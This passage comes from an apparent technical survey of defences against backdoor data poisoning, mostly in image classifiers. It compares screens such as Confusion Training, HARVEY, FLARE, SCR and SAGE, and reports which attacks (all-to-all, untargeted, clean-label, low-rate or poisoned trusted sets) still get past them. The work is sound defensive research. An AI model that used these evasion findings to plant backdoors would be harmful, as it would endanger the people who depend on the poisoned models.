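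One version of the filter compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours, half as many as there are images in a class. If the most common label among the neighbours is a different one, the filter rejects the image. With 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, this left about 32 of them in the data and kept 89% of the clean images. Those 32 were enough. After retraining, the trigger, a small patch of noise, still worked 68.9% of the time. (The 85 images that the 2020 screen missed in one attack, with a different trigger, had done far less harm.)

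To fix this, the method returns a rejected image to the training set with its neighbours' label if the neighbours agree strongly enough. Most poisoned airplane images then appear with the trigger and the label "airplane", which teaches the network to ignore the trigger. Filtering and relabelling together reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2%, while relabelling alone left it at 79.8%.

The filter does not assume that the trigger is additive, and it also worked against patches and warped images. Wang and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who trains a similar network and designs a patch that moves images towards the target class in that network's feature space. After cleansing, this attack succeeded 9.1% of the time with a 3×3-pixel patch and 33.4% of the time with an 11×11-pixel patch. A clean-label attack would probably pass the filter, since its labels match the images.

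The method always rejects some images, even from a clean dataset. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a defender should first check whether the data is poisoned, which the 2020 screen does but their method does not.

Backdoor attacks can also work when a model is trained without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) defends against such attacks by reconstructing the trigger. It cuts candidate triggers out of suspicious images, pastes them onto other images at random positions, and trains a classifier to recognise the resulting images. The defender then removes every training image that the classifier flags.

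### Later uses of reconstruction

Much of the later work on small perturbations concerns finished models. Yang and colleagues trace many errors of the older detectors to natural features. Some classes have such distinctive content that a perturbation as small as a trigger's can push images into them. Their extension penalises perturbations whose features resemble those of clean images from the supposed target class. This makes an ordinary class hard to reach but leaves a backdoored class reachable through its trigger. Adding the penalty to the older detector raised detection of the pixel-replacing patch from 0 to 54% when every other class was a source, but only from 10% to 12% when there was a single source class. False alarms fell from 38% to 28%.

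Their best detector searches for any input that the network assigns to a class by the widest possible margin, instead of a pattern to add to images, with the same penalty on natural features. It detected the patch in more than 90% of runs in both settings and raised false alarms in 4% of runs on clean networks. It needs ten clean images per class, and because it doesn't reconstruct the trigger, it can't be used to identify the poisoned samples.

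*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also looks for an unusually small perturbation, but in a network's inner features instead of the image's pixels. The method then retrains the model to give the right answer despite that perturbation. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that restore suspicious images with generative models, so that the defender can keep them as training data.

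*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a defence for text, reverses the order of the 2020 screen. It first finds suspect samples by clustering, then estimates the trigger from words and phrases that are unusually common among them. It adds these words and phrases to clean sentences and trains the model on the resulting pairs. If the clustering picks the wrong samples, the estimated trigger will be wrong too, and the experiments didn't measure how often that happened.

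## Using differences in how poisoned samples are learned

Several screens assume that the link between trigger and target class is simpler than the ordinary content of a class. To learn that a faint pattern means "bird", a network needs only one feature that looks the same in every poisoned picture, whereas recognising real birds requires combining beaks, wings and feathers that differ from picture to picture. If the assumption holds, the network should learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones, or keep predicting their labels more reliably when something disturbs it. Such a difference could identify the poisoned samples even if they form no separate group in the features and nobody can reconstruct the trigger.

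Not every study has found that networks learn poisoned samples before clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which assumes that they do, cites an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training. It adds that this study covered only BadNets attacks, a simple type in which the attacker pastes a small patch into each picture.

### Samples whose loss falls fastest

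In a classifier, the loss of a sample is normally −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for the samples whose loss falls fastest, then uses them to remove the backdoor from the model. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect set for 20 epochs (passes through the data), using a modified loss.
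2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the other 99%.
4. Unlearn the isolated samples for five epochs by adjusting the network to raise its loss on them.

For a sample with ordinary loss L, the modified loss is

sign(L − γ) · L

While L is above the threshold γ, training lowers it as usual. Once L drops below γ, the sign changes and training raises it again. The loss of clean samples should therefore stay around γ, while the loss of poisoned samples should fall fast enough to drop below it. The right γ depends on the attack. If it is too small, the method may not suppress the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network has difficulty learning the clean samples. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values between 0 and 0.5 and reported the best result, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure which value works best.

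The method does not have to find every poisoned sample, but most of the samples it isolates must be poisoned. If 5,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, it isolates at most 500 of them, but unlearning those 500 can weaken the trigger rule the model learned from all 5,000.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the method on a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.4% for BadNets and from 100% to 6.6% for an attack that blends a faint picture into each image. WaNet, which warps images slightly, still succeeded 55.8% of the time. Clean accuracy averaged 88.5% over six attacks, compared with 93.7% without a defence.

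Qi and colleagues made the test harder by trying to use the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. At these rates, the trigger still worked more than 95% of the time after Anti-Backdoor Learning in five of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. One of the five uses a different trigger for every image. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the same attack with more poison and a tuned γ, and the method reduced its success rate to 6.3%.

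### Predictions that survive a disturbance

A defender can also test how stable the network's predictions are after training. *PSBD* (2024) does this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. It looks for prediction shifts, which are changes in a sample's predicted class when dropout is on. Training on poisoned data made these shifts stronger for clean samples and suppressed them for poisoned ones, so samples whose predictions don't change are suspect. Measuring only how uncertain the predictions became under dropout did not separate the two groups well enough. In a network trained on unpoisoned data, about 60% of the clean training samples whose predictions shifted moved to the same class.

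Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), report what looks like the opposite. They rotated and distorted the training images and measured how far the features of each one moved:

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

f(x) stands for the features of image x, and τ for the distortion. The features of poisoned images moved further than those of clean ones. The two findings are compatible because rotating an image also changes its trigger, so the network classifies a poisoned airplane as an airplane again. Dropout leaves the image unchanged. A firmly learned trigger can therefore make a prediction more or less stable, depending on whether the defender disturbs the image or the network.

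Their method, D-ST, labels the 5% of samples that move most as poisoned and the 20% that move least as clean, and leaves the rest undecided. It learns features from all the images, using labels only for the clean group. It then trains the final layer on the clean group while raising the loss on the poisoned group. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran D-ST on a much smaller network, the attacks' average success rate was 82.9%. They suspect that the small network could not learn the ordinary classes well enough for the method to sort the samples.

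### Disrupting everything except the trigger

All these methods rely on a difference in how the model learns poisoned and clean samples, and they fail if it does not appear. Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should try to create this difference by interfering with the inspection model's training. Their main example, Confusion Training, uses trusted clean samples with wrong labels to destroy the network's ability to recognize the ordinary classes, then checks which training samples it can still classify.

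1. Train an inspection model on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on small batches from the suspect set, each paired with a batch of trusted samples that carry random wrong labels.
3. Discard the suspect samples with the highest loss and repeat the process with the rest.
4. Flag every training sample whose label the final model still predicts.

Each update in the second step reduces the loss

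[ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(trusted batch with wrong labels)] / λ

where λ − 1 is greater than 1, so the wrong labels count for more than the labels in the suspect set. A trusted picture of a bird might carry the label "truck" in one update and "frog" in the next. The network cannot memorise labels that keep changing, and it loses the connection between the look of a bird and the label "bird". None of the trusted pictures contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the rule that the pattern means "bird". In the end the network should misclassify real birds and still classify the poisoned airplanes as "bird".

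The random labels always exclude the correct one, so the network matches the labels of clean samples less often than it would by guessing. With ten classes, guessing would match a tenth of those labels, and the screen would flag about 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The defender doesn't need to label the trusted images, because the inspection model's original predictions are accurate enough to show which label to avoid. Discarding samples in the third step raises the share of poison in the remaining data, which further strengthens the learned link between the trigger and the target label. The full method also uses a statistical test similar to SCAn's to look for target classes, and removes samples only from those classes.

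Qi and colleagues proved for a simplified case, a linear model with two classes of bell-shaped data, that training on confused data can separate clean from poisoned samples with very few errors. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found at least 96% of the poisoned samples and flagged between 0.3% and 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. The eleven attacks included TaCT and two designed to keep the features of poisoned samples close to those of clean ones. SCAn found none of the poisoned samples in these three attacks. On ImageNet, with 1% of the data poisoned, Confusion Training found at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples in three attacks.

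The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues explain that it needs a network that trains easily, because the network has to keep learning the trigger while the wrong labels disrupt everything else. These results used 2,000 trusted samples, and with fewer the method flagged many more clean images.

*ASSET* (2023) also trains against the ordinary content of the data. It trains a model to lower a loss on trusted clean samples while raising the same loss on the suspect set. The two effects largely cancel out for clean samples in the suspect set, because these resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned samples resemble no trusted sample, so their loss rises and the screen can pick them out. The tests covered dirty-label and clean-label attacks at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.05%, which would be 25 images in a set of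 50,000.

### Strengthening a weak backdoor

A defender may prefer to keep an existing screen and give it a better inspection model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* that screens do badly when an attack uses few poisoned samples or a faint trigger. They measured a backdoor's strength by averaging the largest changes in individual neurons' outputs when the trigger is added to a clean image. Across various attacks, screens and poisoning rates, this strength had a correlation of 0.71 with the screens' performance.

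A defender cannot add more poison or make an unknown trigger bolder, so Zhang and colleagues changed the training algorithm. Sharpness-aware minimisation, originally a way to make networks perform better on new data, looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low even after a small change ε to them:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

In their experiments, such training strengthened the response of neurons that already responded strongly to the trigger, and could weaken the response of other neurons. A proof for a small two-layer network shows that, for neurons closely tied to the backdoor, each update raises the response to a poisoned sample more than an ordinary update would. The features of clean samples also spread out more, which could hide this increase. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the features before screening them, much as SPECTRE does, but using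 250 trusted clean samples per class.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, each poisoning 5% of the data. The table gives the average change in percentage points for five screens. Beatrix, the only one not yet described, compares higher-order statistics of a sample's features with those of clean samples.

| Screen | Change in true positive rate | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
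| Beatrix | +85.5 | −2.3 |
| SPECTRE | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 | +4.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | +24.2 | −1.3 |
| SCAn | +3.2 | 0.0 |

Results for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. The share of poisoned samples that Activation Clustering found rose from under 3% to over 97% in three attacks and changed little in the other seven. For BadNets, where it already found 96.8%, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, or about 6,300 clean images. SCAn gained little because it already did well on most of the attacks.

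Sharpness-aware training also accounts for most of the improvement in the tests where Zhang and colleagues separated its effect from that of rescaling. On the blended-picture attack, Spectral Signatures found 33% of the poisoned samples with neither change, 60% with rescaling alone, 91% with sharpness-aware training alone and 95% with both.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the screens still found less than 60% of the poisoned samples on average. The attacks worked only 31.8% of the time at that rate, so in many cases the model had barely learned a backdoor that could be strengthened.

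### A model that knows mainly the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger take the idea of strengthening the backdoor to its extreme. Their method, HARVEY, builds a model that has learned mainly the backdoor and uses it to recognise poisoned samples. Many other defences try to learn a clean model from the poisoned data and use it to recognise clean samples, but they argue that the backdoor is easier to learn. HARVEY needs no trusted clean samples.

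1. Train an ordinary network on the suspect set for 20 epochs and select the half of the samples with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new network, the reference model, on the selected samples for ten epochs, then have it unlearn the samples that currently count as clean for one epoch.
3. Count every sample to whose label the reference model gives a probability above one half as poisoned. Select the half of these with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.
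4. Check the samples that count as poisoned at the end against the reference model from the first round, and return those that it does not recognise to the clean set.
5. Train the final model on the clean set.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and nearly all of them are among the 25,000 that the first step selects. The poisoned share then rises from 10% to almost 20%, which makes the backdoor easier to learn in the next round. The fourth step is necessary because the last reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also assigns most clean images of the target class to that class. The reference model from the first round has learned enough about ordinary images to tell them apart.

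Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of their success to a different loss, reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label probability p is

C · (1 − p)

with C a positive constant. This loss ranks samples in exactly the same order as the usual −log p, since both fall as p rises. Its advantage is that it has a fixed range, so that the midpoint C/2 always means p = 1/2. In a comparison, Zhao and Wressnegger replaced it with −log p and a threshold of 5.0, and accuracy after a BadNets attack fell from 93.3% to 89.9%. But that threshold counts a sample as poisoned as soon as the model gives its label a probability of 0.7%, so the comparison says more about the threshold than about the loss.

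With a ResNet-18 and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (5% in the clean-label attack), HARVEY found between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned images in each of six attacks. Afterwards, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and average accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. But HARVEY also removes many clean images. In the BadNets attack, it removed about 4,000 of them, and only 56% of the images it removed were poisoned. The procedure took just under an hour, compared with half an hour for ordinary training.

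An attacker who knows the method could put other easy-to-learn samples in the training set. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this by replacing clean images with many copies of a single airplane picture. HARVEY still kept the success rate of every attack at or below 2.6%, but it removed more clean images, and accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%.

### What the methods remove from clean data

Anti-Backdoor Learning and D-ST, like Spectral Signatures, always isolate a fixed share of the samples. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 500 clean images and D-ST labels 2,500 clean images as poisoned. Both methods then train the network to get these images wrong, which can do more harm than deleting them. If only 50 images are poisoned, at least 450 of the 500 that Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns are still clean.

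Qi and colleagues found that Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data from 94.1% to 91.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 97.0% to 84.0% for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, though the GTSRB result varied considerably between runs.

Confusion Training also flagged clean samples in every unpoisoned set, although it does not remove a fixed share. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10, 3.3% of GTSRB, 4.0% of a malware-detection dataset, and 0.1% of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this was about 1,100 images, and accuracy fell to 92.2%. *FLARE* reports higher figures for the same method, 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

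HARVEY hardly affected accuracy on unpoisoned data, lowering it from 93.9% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and by at most 1.3 percentage points on the other combinations of dataset and network. Zhao and Wressnegger do not report how many images the method removed in these runs. Its first step always selects half of the set, so on clean data the reference model presumably learns the easiest images. Removing some of those may barely reduce accuracy, because a network can learn the same content from similar images. HARVEY has no step that determines whether a dataset is clean, so the small loss of accuracy does not mean that it identified these datasets as clean.

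### Triggers that are no easier to learn

The assumption behind all these methods is doubtful for all-to-all attacks, in which the target label depends on the source class. A network has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger to apply such a rule, so it is unlikely to learn the backdoor before it learns the classes.

Hou, Luo and colleagues, who developed FLARE, checked this by tracking the success rates of two attacks, BadNets and WaNet, through the first ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. With a single target class, the success rates quickly approached 100%. In the all-to-all versions, they stayed below the network's clean accuracy. The researchers also tried untargeted attacks, in which each poisoned image gets a random label and the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. These attacks had success rates near zero at first, but later in training they reached 92.5% for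 BadNets and 75.6% for WaNet.

In the all-to-all and untargeted attacks, altering the images or the network's weights also reduced confidence in the predictions about as much for poisoned samples as for clean ones. The table shows how this affects three screens on CIFAR-10, with a pasted patch as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned. IBD-PSC scales up the network's weights and flags samples whose predictions do not change.

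| Share of poisoned samples found | One target class | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 99.5% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| IBD-PSC | 100% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

FLARE's result for Confusion Training is hard to reconcile with the original paper's. Qi and colleagues anticipated that a trigger whose effect depends on the ordinary classes might defeat their method, so they tested an all-to-all attack with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. They found 86.6% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 2.2%. They suggest that poisoned samples remain unlike anything in the clean data, so the network can fit them even when it can no longer recognize the ordinary classes. In FLARE's test, which used ten times as much poison, Confusion Training found almost none of it. Neither paper explains the difference, but given the earlier result,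 the trigger's dependence on the classes cannot be the whole reason Confusion Training failed in FLARE's test.

Qi and colleagues also tested a trigger that rotates the whole image without adding anything to it. Confusion Training found 83.6% of the samples poisoned this way, a lower percentage than in any of its main CIFAR-10 tests.

Clean-label attacks are less of a problem for these methods than for screens that compare an image with its label, because such an attack still has to make the network rely on the trigger. Confusion Training found all the poisoned samples in two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, and HARVEY found 99.9% in one of them when half the target class was poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the success rate of that attack to 0.8%, though accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 79.4%.

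FLARE, however, reports that Confusion Training found none of the poisoned samples in the same attack. The poisoning rate is probably the reason. A clean-label attack that poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 poisons the entire target class, leaving no clean images of that class for comparison. Consistent with this, a network trained on the poisoned set classified 84.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a clean network, which is about the drop expected from failing on one of the ten classes. FLARE's own method found all the poisoned images in this test, but accuracy after retraining was still only 84.6% because removing them left the class empty.

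Low poisoning rates are harder for methods that only observe training. With fewer poisoned samples, the trigger has less influence on each update, so the network no longer learns it as far ahead of the ordinary classes. Confusion Training found close to 100% of the poisoned samples in most attacks at every rate from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.1%, it did somewhat worse only against attacks designed to make poisoned samples hard to distinguish by their features.

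How the defender trains the network also affects which samples are easier to learn. DBD, one of the methods that Zhao and Wressnegger compared with theirs, first learns features without labels for 1,000 epochs, then uses labels to train only the final layer for ten epochs. As in the cleansing method of Wang and colleagues, the features of poisoned samples then don't match their false labels, so the network learns clean samples faster. DBD treats the half of the dataset with the higher loss as suspect. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the losses of clean and poisoned samples overlapped heavily, all six attacks still succeeded 100% of the time.

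### Looking at every layer

Hou and colleagues concluded that a screen should not depend on the backdoor being easy to learn or on any single layer of the network. They plotted the features of poisoned and clean images layer by layer and found that the layers where the two groups separated varied by attack. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, the groups were separate in the early and middle layers but not in the deeper ones, which most older screens use. In the all-to-all WaNet attack, the groups were not visibly separate in most layers.

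FLARE therefore combines all of the hidden layers:

1. Train an inspection model on the suspect set.
2. For every channel of every hidden layer, find the most unusual activation that an image produces, whether unusually high or low.
3. Join these values into one long description of the image and compress it.
4. Group all images, regardless of label, by how densely they lie together. If the largest group is not stable, drop the last layer from the descriptions and try again.
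5. Divide the dataset into two clusters and remove the more stable one.

The second step uses the mean and variance that the network stores for each channel to put activations from different layers on one scale. Dropping the last layers keeps clean images together, because those layers separate the classes and would split the clean data into many clusters.

To measure the stability of a cluster, the method gradually raises the density that images must have to count as neighbours. If a cluster first appears at density λₛ and splits into smaller ones at λₑ, its stability is

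κ = λₑ − λₛ

Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should form a tight cluster that stays together over a wide range of densities. Clusters of clean images should break up sooner. Unlike Activation Clustering, FLARE does not use cluster size to decide which cluster is poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, FLARE found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the remaining one, the untargeted version of WaNet. The 22 attacks included seven all-to-all and seven untargeted ones. FLARE never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean images. Extracting and grouping the features took three minutes, while training the network took 23.

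The result depends on the threshold for what counts as a stable group in the fourth step. The default is 0.02, and the method worked equally well at 0.01 and 0.03. At 0.04, the false positive rate in the clean-label attack rose from 0% to 33.9%, and at 0.05 it reached 40.7% in the all-to-all BadNets attack. Hou and colleagues could see where the safe range ended because they knew which images were poisoned. They did not test poisoning rates below 2%, and a tight cluster may be much harder to find among 50 poisoned images than among 1,000.

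FLARE assumes that poisoned images stay together more firmly than clean ones, instead of assuming that a trigger is easy to learn. The Adap-Patch attack weakens this assumption by adding the trigger to some images without changing their labels, so that the trigger alone no longer distinguishes the poisoned group. FLARE still found 92.1% of the poisoned images in this attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. However, it always removes one of its two clusters, even from clean data, so it could remove a legitimate set of near-identical photographs that form a tight cluster. It flagged 0.01% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, or about five images, but 2.9% in an unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet.

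## What a small set of trusted clean samples adds

A small set of trusted clean samples can make a screen much more accurate against the attacks that researchers have tested. SCAn, AGPD and Confusion Training all need such a set. It is usually too small to train a good classifier, and no number of clean samples can overcome the limit on universal detectors.

Defences vary widely in how many samples they need and of what kind. Han and colleagues list defences that assume 100 clean images, others that assume 1,000, and one that assumes a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. SCR, the screen that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses 30 labelled samples per class. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10 (0.6% of the training set), 3,000 for CIFAR-100 (6%) and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet (also 6%).

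*ASSET* assumes less because its clean samples need no labels, so it can also screen the unlabelled data from which some networks learn features. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the data's source was once clean. Wikipedia, for example, periodically publishes copies of its content, and an attacker can insert false material just before a copy is made, too late for the community to correct it. A defender who trusts an older copy has a large clean sample, but ordinary content also changes between copies.

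Trusted samples show roughly how much clean samples vary. In the running example, 30 trusted birds would give an idea of how much real birds differ from each other. Trusted samples also help the defender decide which samples to flag. Spectral Signatures removes a number of samples that depends on the defender's guess about the amount of poison. A defender with trusted samples can score them the same way as the training samples and flag any training sample that scores well above them, without knowing the poisoning rate.

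### Reconstructing each sample from clean ones

SCR trains an inspection model on the suspect data and computes the features h of every training sample and every trusted sample. It then tries to rebuild each training sample as a weighted average of the trusted samples with the same label. If h₁, h₂, … are their features, it chooses the weights α that minimise

‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

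The λ term discourages the method from putting all the weight on a few trusted samples. What the reconstruction fails to explain is the residual:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

Suppose each sample has two features, the class has two trusted samples at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and λ is zero. SCR rebuilds a clean bird at (3, 0.2) as (3, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.2). It rebuilds two poisoned airplanes at (1, 5) and (3, 5) as (1, 0) and (3, 0). Both leave a residual of (0, 5), because no average of the trusted samples can reproduce the trigger's effect.

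A large residual alone is weak evidence of poison, since an unusual clean bird may resemble none of the trusted ones. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples share. It describes the residuals of each class c as a mixture of two bell-shaped groups:

p(r) = (1 − π) · N(0, I) + π · N(u, I)

One group is centred on zero, where residuals should lie if the trusted samples explain everything. The method estimates the other group's centre u and share π from the data. The strength of the shift is U = ‖u‖/√d, where d is the number of features.

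### Which class stands out?

Even clean classes show some shift, so SCR compares the classes with each other. It subtracts the median strength over all classes and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the classes from that median:

Z = (U − median) / MAD

A class is suspect if its Z is above 10. Suppose nine clean classes have strengths of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, and "bird" has 0.60. The median is 0.235 and the MAD is 0.015. "Bird" has a Z of (0.60 − 0.235)/0.015, or about 24, while the next highest class has 1.7. If no class has a Z above 10, SCR removes nothing. It found no suspect class in the unpoisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although three datasets are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

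Within a suspect class, SCR scores each sample by how far its residual lies along the shared direction, s = r · u/‖u‖. It scores the trusted samples of the class too, rebuilding each one from the others so that none can explain itself. If the m trusted samples have a mean score s̄ and a standard deviation σ, SCR flags every training sample that scores above

s̄ + t · σ · √(1 + 1/m)

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 trusted samples, the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations above their mean.

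Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, most of them at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every attack, and its average was higher than that of any of the eight other detectors compared. One of the attacks, BAAT, uses a natural-looking image attribute as its trigger and leaves the labels correct. Its poisoned images overlapped with clean ones in the features but were visibly separate from them in the residuals.

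### Which steps matter

The researchers then replaced or removed one step at a time. The table shows the average share of poisoned samples found, and then the average share of clean samples flagged.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the mean of the trusted samples | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
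| Subtract the nearest trusted sample | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.01% | 65.6% / 0.04% |
| Score by the size of the residual | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |
| No comparison between classes | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Subtracting the mean shifts all the features of a class by the same amount, so the version that does this shows how well the later steps work on ordinary features. They work well on CIFAR-10, where individual reconstruction adds only nine percentage points to the share of poisoned samples found. On Tiny ImageNet, individual reconstruction more than doubles that share.

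Without the comparison between classes, the false positive rate rises sharply because SCR fits the direction u to the same samples it scores. In a clean class, u follows an accidental pattern in the training samples, so they score higher along it than the trusted samples do. A threshold meant to flag about 1% of clean samples then flags far more. SCR can find the poison in the target class, but its low false positive rate depends on inferring that class correctly.

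The same effect probably inflates the false positives in the target class. In the BAAT attack on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 2.4%, or about 1,200 images if this is a share of all clean images. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, only the target class passed the comparison, so at that rate SCR would have discarded more than a quarter of the clean images in that class.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of trusted samples per class from 3 to 50. Detection was worst with very few samples and improved little beyond 30, though false positives kept falling as the sets grew. Very small sets do poorly partly because they cannot cover the normal variety of a class. They also raise the threshold for flagging a sample. With three trusted samples, the threshold is eight standard deviations above their mean instead of 2.5, and the standard deviation itself is a poor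 estimate.

The choice of inspection model mattered much less. With four networks, including VGG-16, on which Confusion Training often failed, SCR found an average of at least 98.9% of the poisoned samples and flagged less than 2% of the clean ones.

### Adding verified poisoned samples

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, needs far fewer samples but a different kind of knowledge. For CIFAR-10, it uses 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Fitting a classifier to so few images would not work, so SAGE compares each training image with all 22, using features from a network trained on other data. Its estimate of the probability that image i is poisoned is

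gᵢ = Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ)

Here simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of image i and verified example j, and gⱼ is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. The scale τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes image i if gᵢ is at least 0.5.

An image equally similar to all 22 examples scores 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, an image has to be more similar to the two poisoned examples than to the twenty clean ones by about ln(10)/τ. With τ = 13, one of the values the researchers report, that is 0.18 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

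SAGE did best against triggerless attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture. On CIFAR-10, it found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. It was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three other clean-label attacks still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time.

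The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took the examples evenly from all classes, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they drew them at random without regard to class. A random draw can leave out a class such as frogs, and clean frog images then resemble none of the verified examples.

SAGE suits a defender who has already found part of an attack, perhaps while investigating an incident, and wants to find the rest. It works only if the known poisoned images resemble the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, which would probably weaken the attack, but the researchers have not tested this.

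### Where do clean samples come from?

A defender can get clean samples by taking new photographs or buying data from a trusted supplier, but these samples may differ from the training data in ways unrelated to poison. Samples from the suspect set avoid this problem, but someone has to verify that they are clean.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can pick out clean samples by hand. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned, and had three professional annotators inspect each set. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and correct labels. Against dirty-label backdoors, they missed only 10.8% of the poisoned images but also rejected about 9% of the clean ones. At these rates, the images they accepted would still be about 1.3% poisoned in a dirty-label attack and 9.5% poisoned in an attack that leaves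 the labels correct.

A defence can fail even if only 1% of its trusted set is bad. Researchers tested this by putting bad samples into the trusted sets of five defences. Only one of the five, the frequency detector, looks for poisoned samples, which it recognises by unusual patterns in their frequency spectrum.

| Defence and measure | Bad samples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad samples |
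|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned samples found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: recognition of backdoored models (50% is guessing) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: attack success rate after repairing the model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate after repairing the model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on partly wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

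Screens vary widely in how sensitive they are to poison among the trusted samples, so these results do not show how other screens would respond. SCAn still works with some poison among its trusted samples, probably because it uses them only to estimate normal variation, and a few bad samples have little effect on that estimate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that repeatedly makes small changes to a trained model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted samples. It also averages over the trusted samples, so one bad sample should change the average only a little.

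SCR may be more vulnerable, because it chooses the most useful trusted samples for each reconstruction. Suppose a poisoned airplane at (1, 5) gets into the trusted set of the earlier example. SCR can then reconstruct the poisoned training sample at (1, 5) with no residual, and the residual for the one at (3, 5) shrinks from (0, 5) to about (1.5, 0.9). The λ term would reduce this effect by spreading the weights. SAGE has a similar weakness, since a poisoned example marked as clean would make similar poisoned examples look cleaner. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

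### Sifting a clean subset from the suspect data

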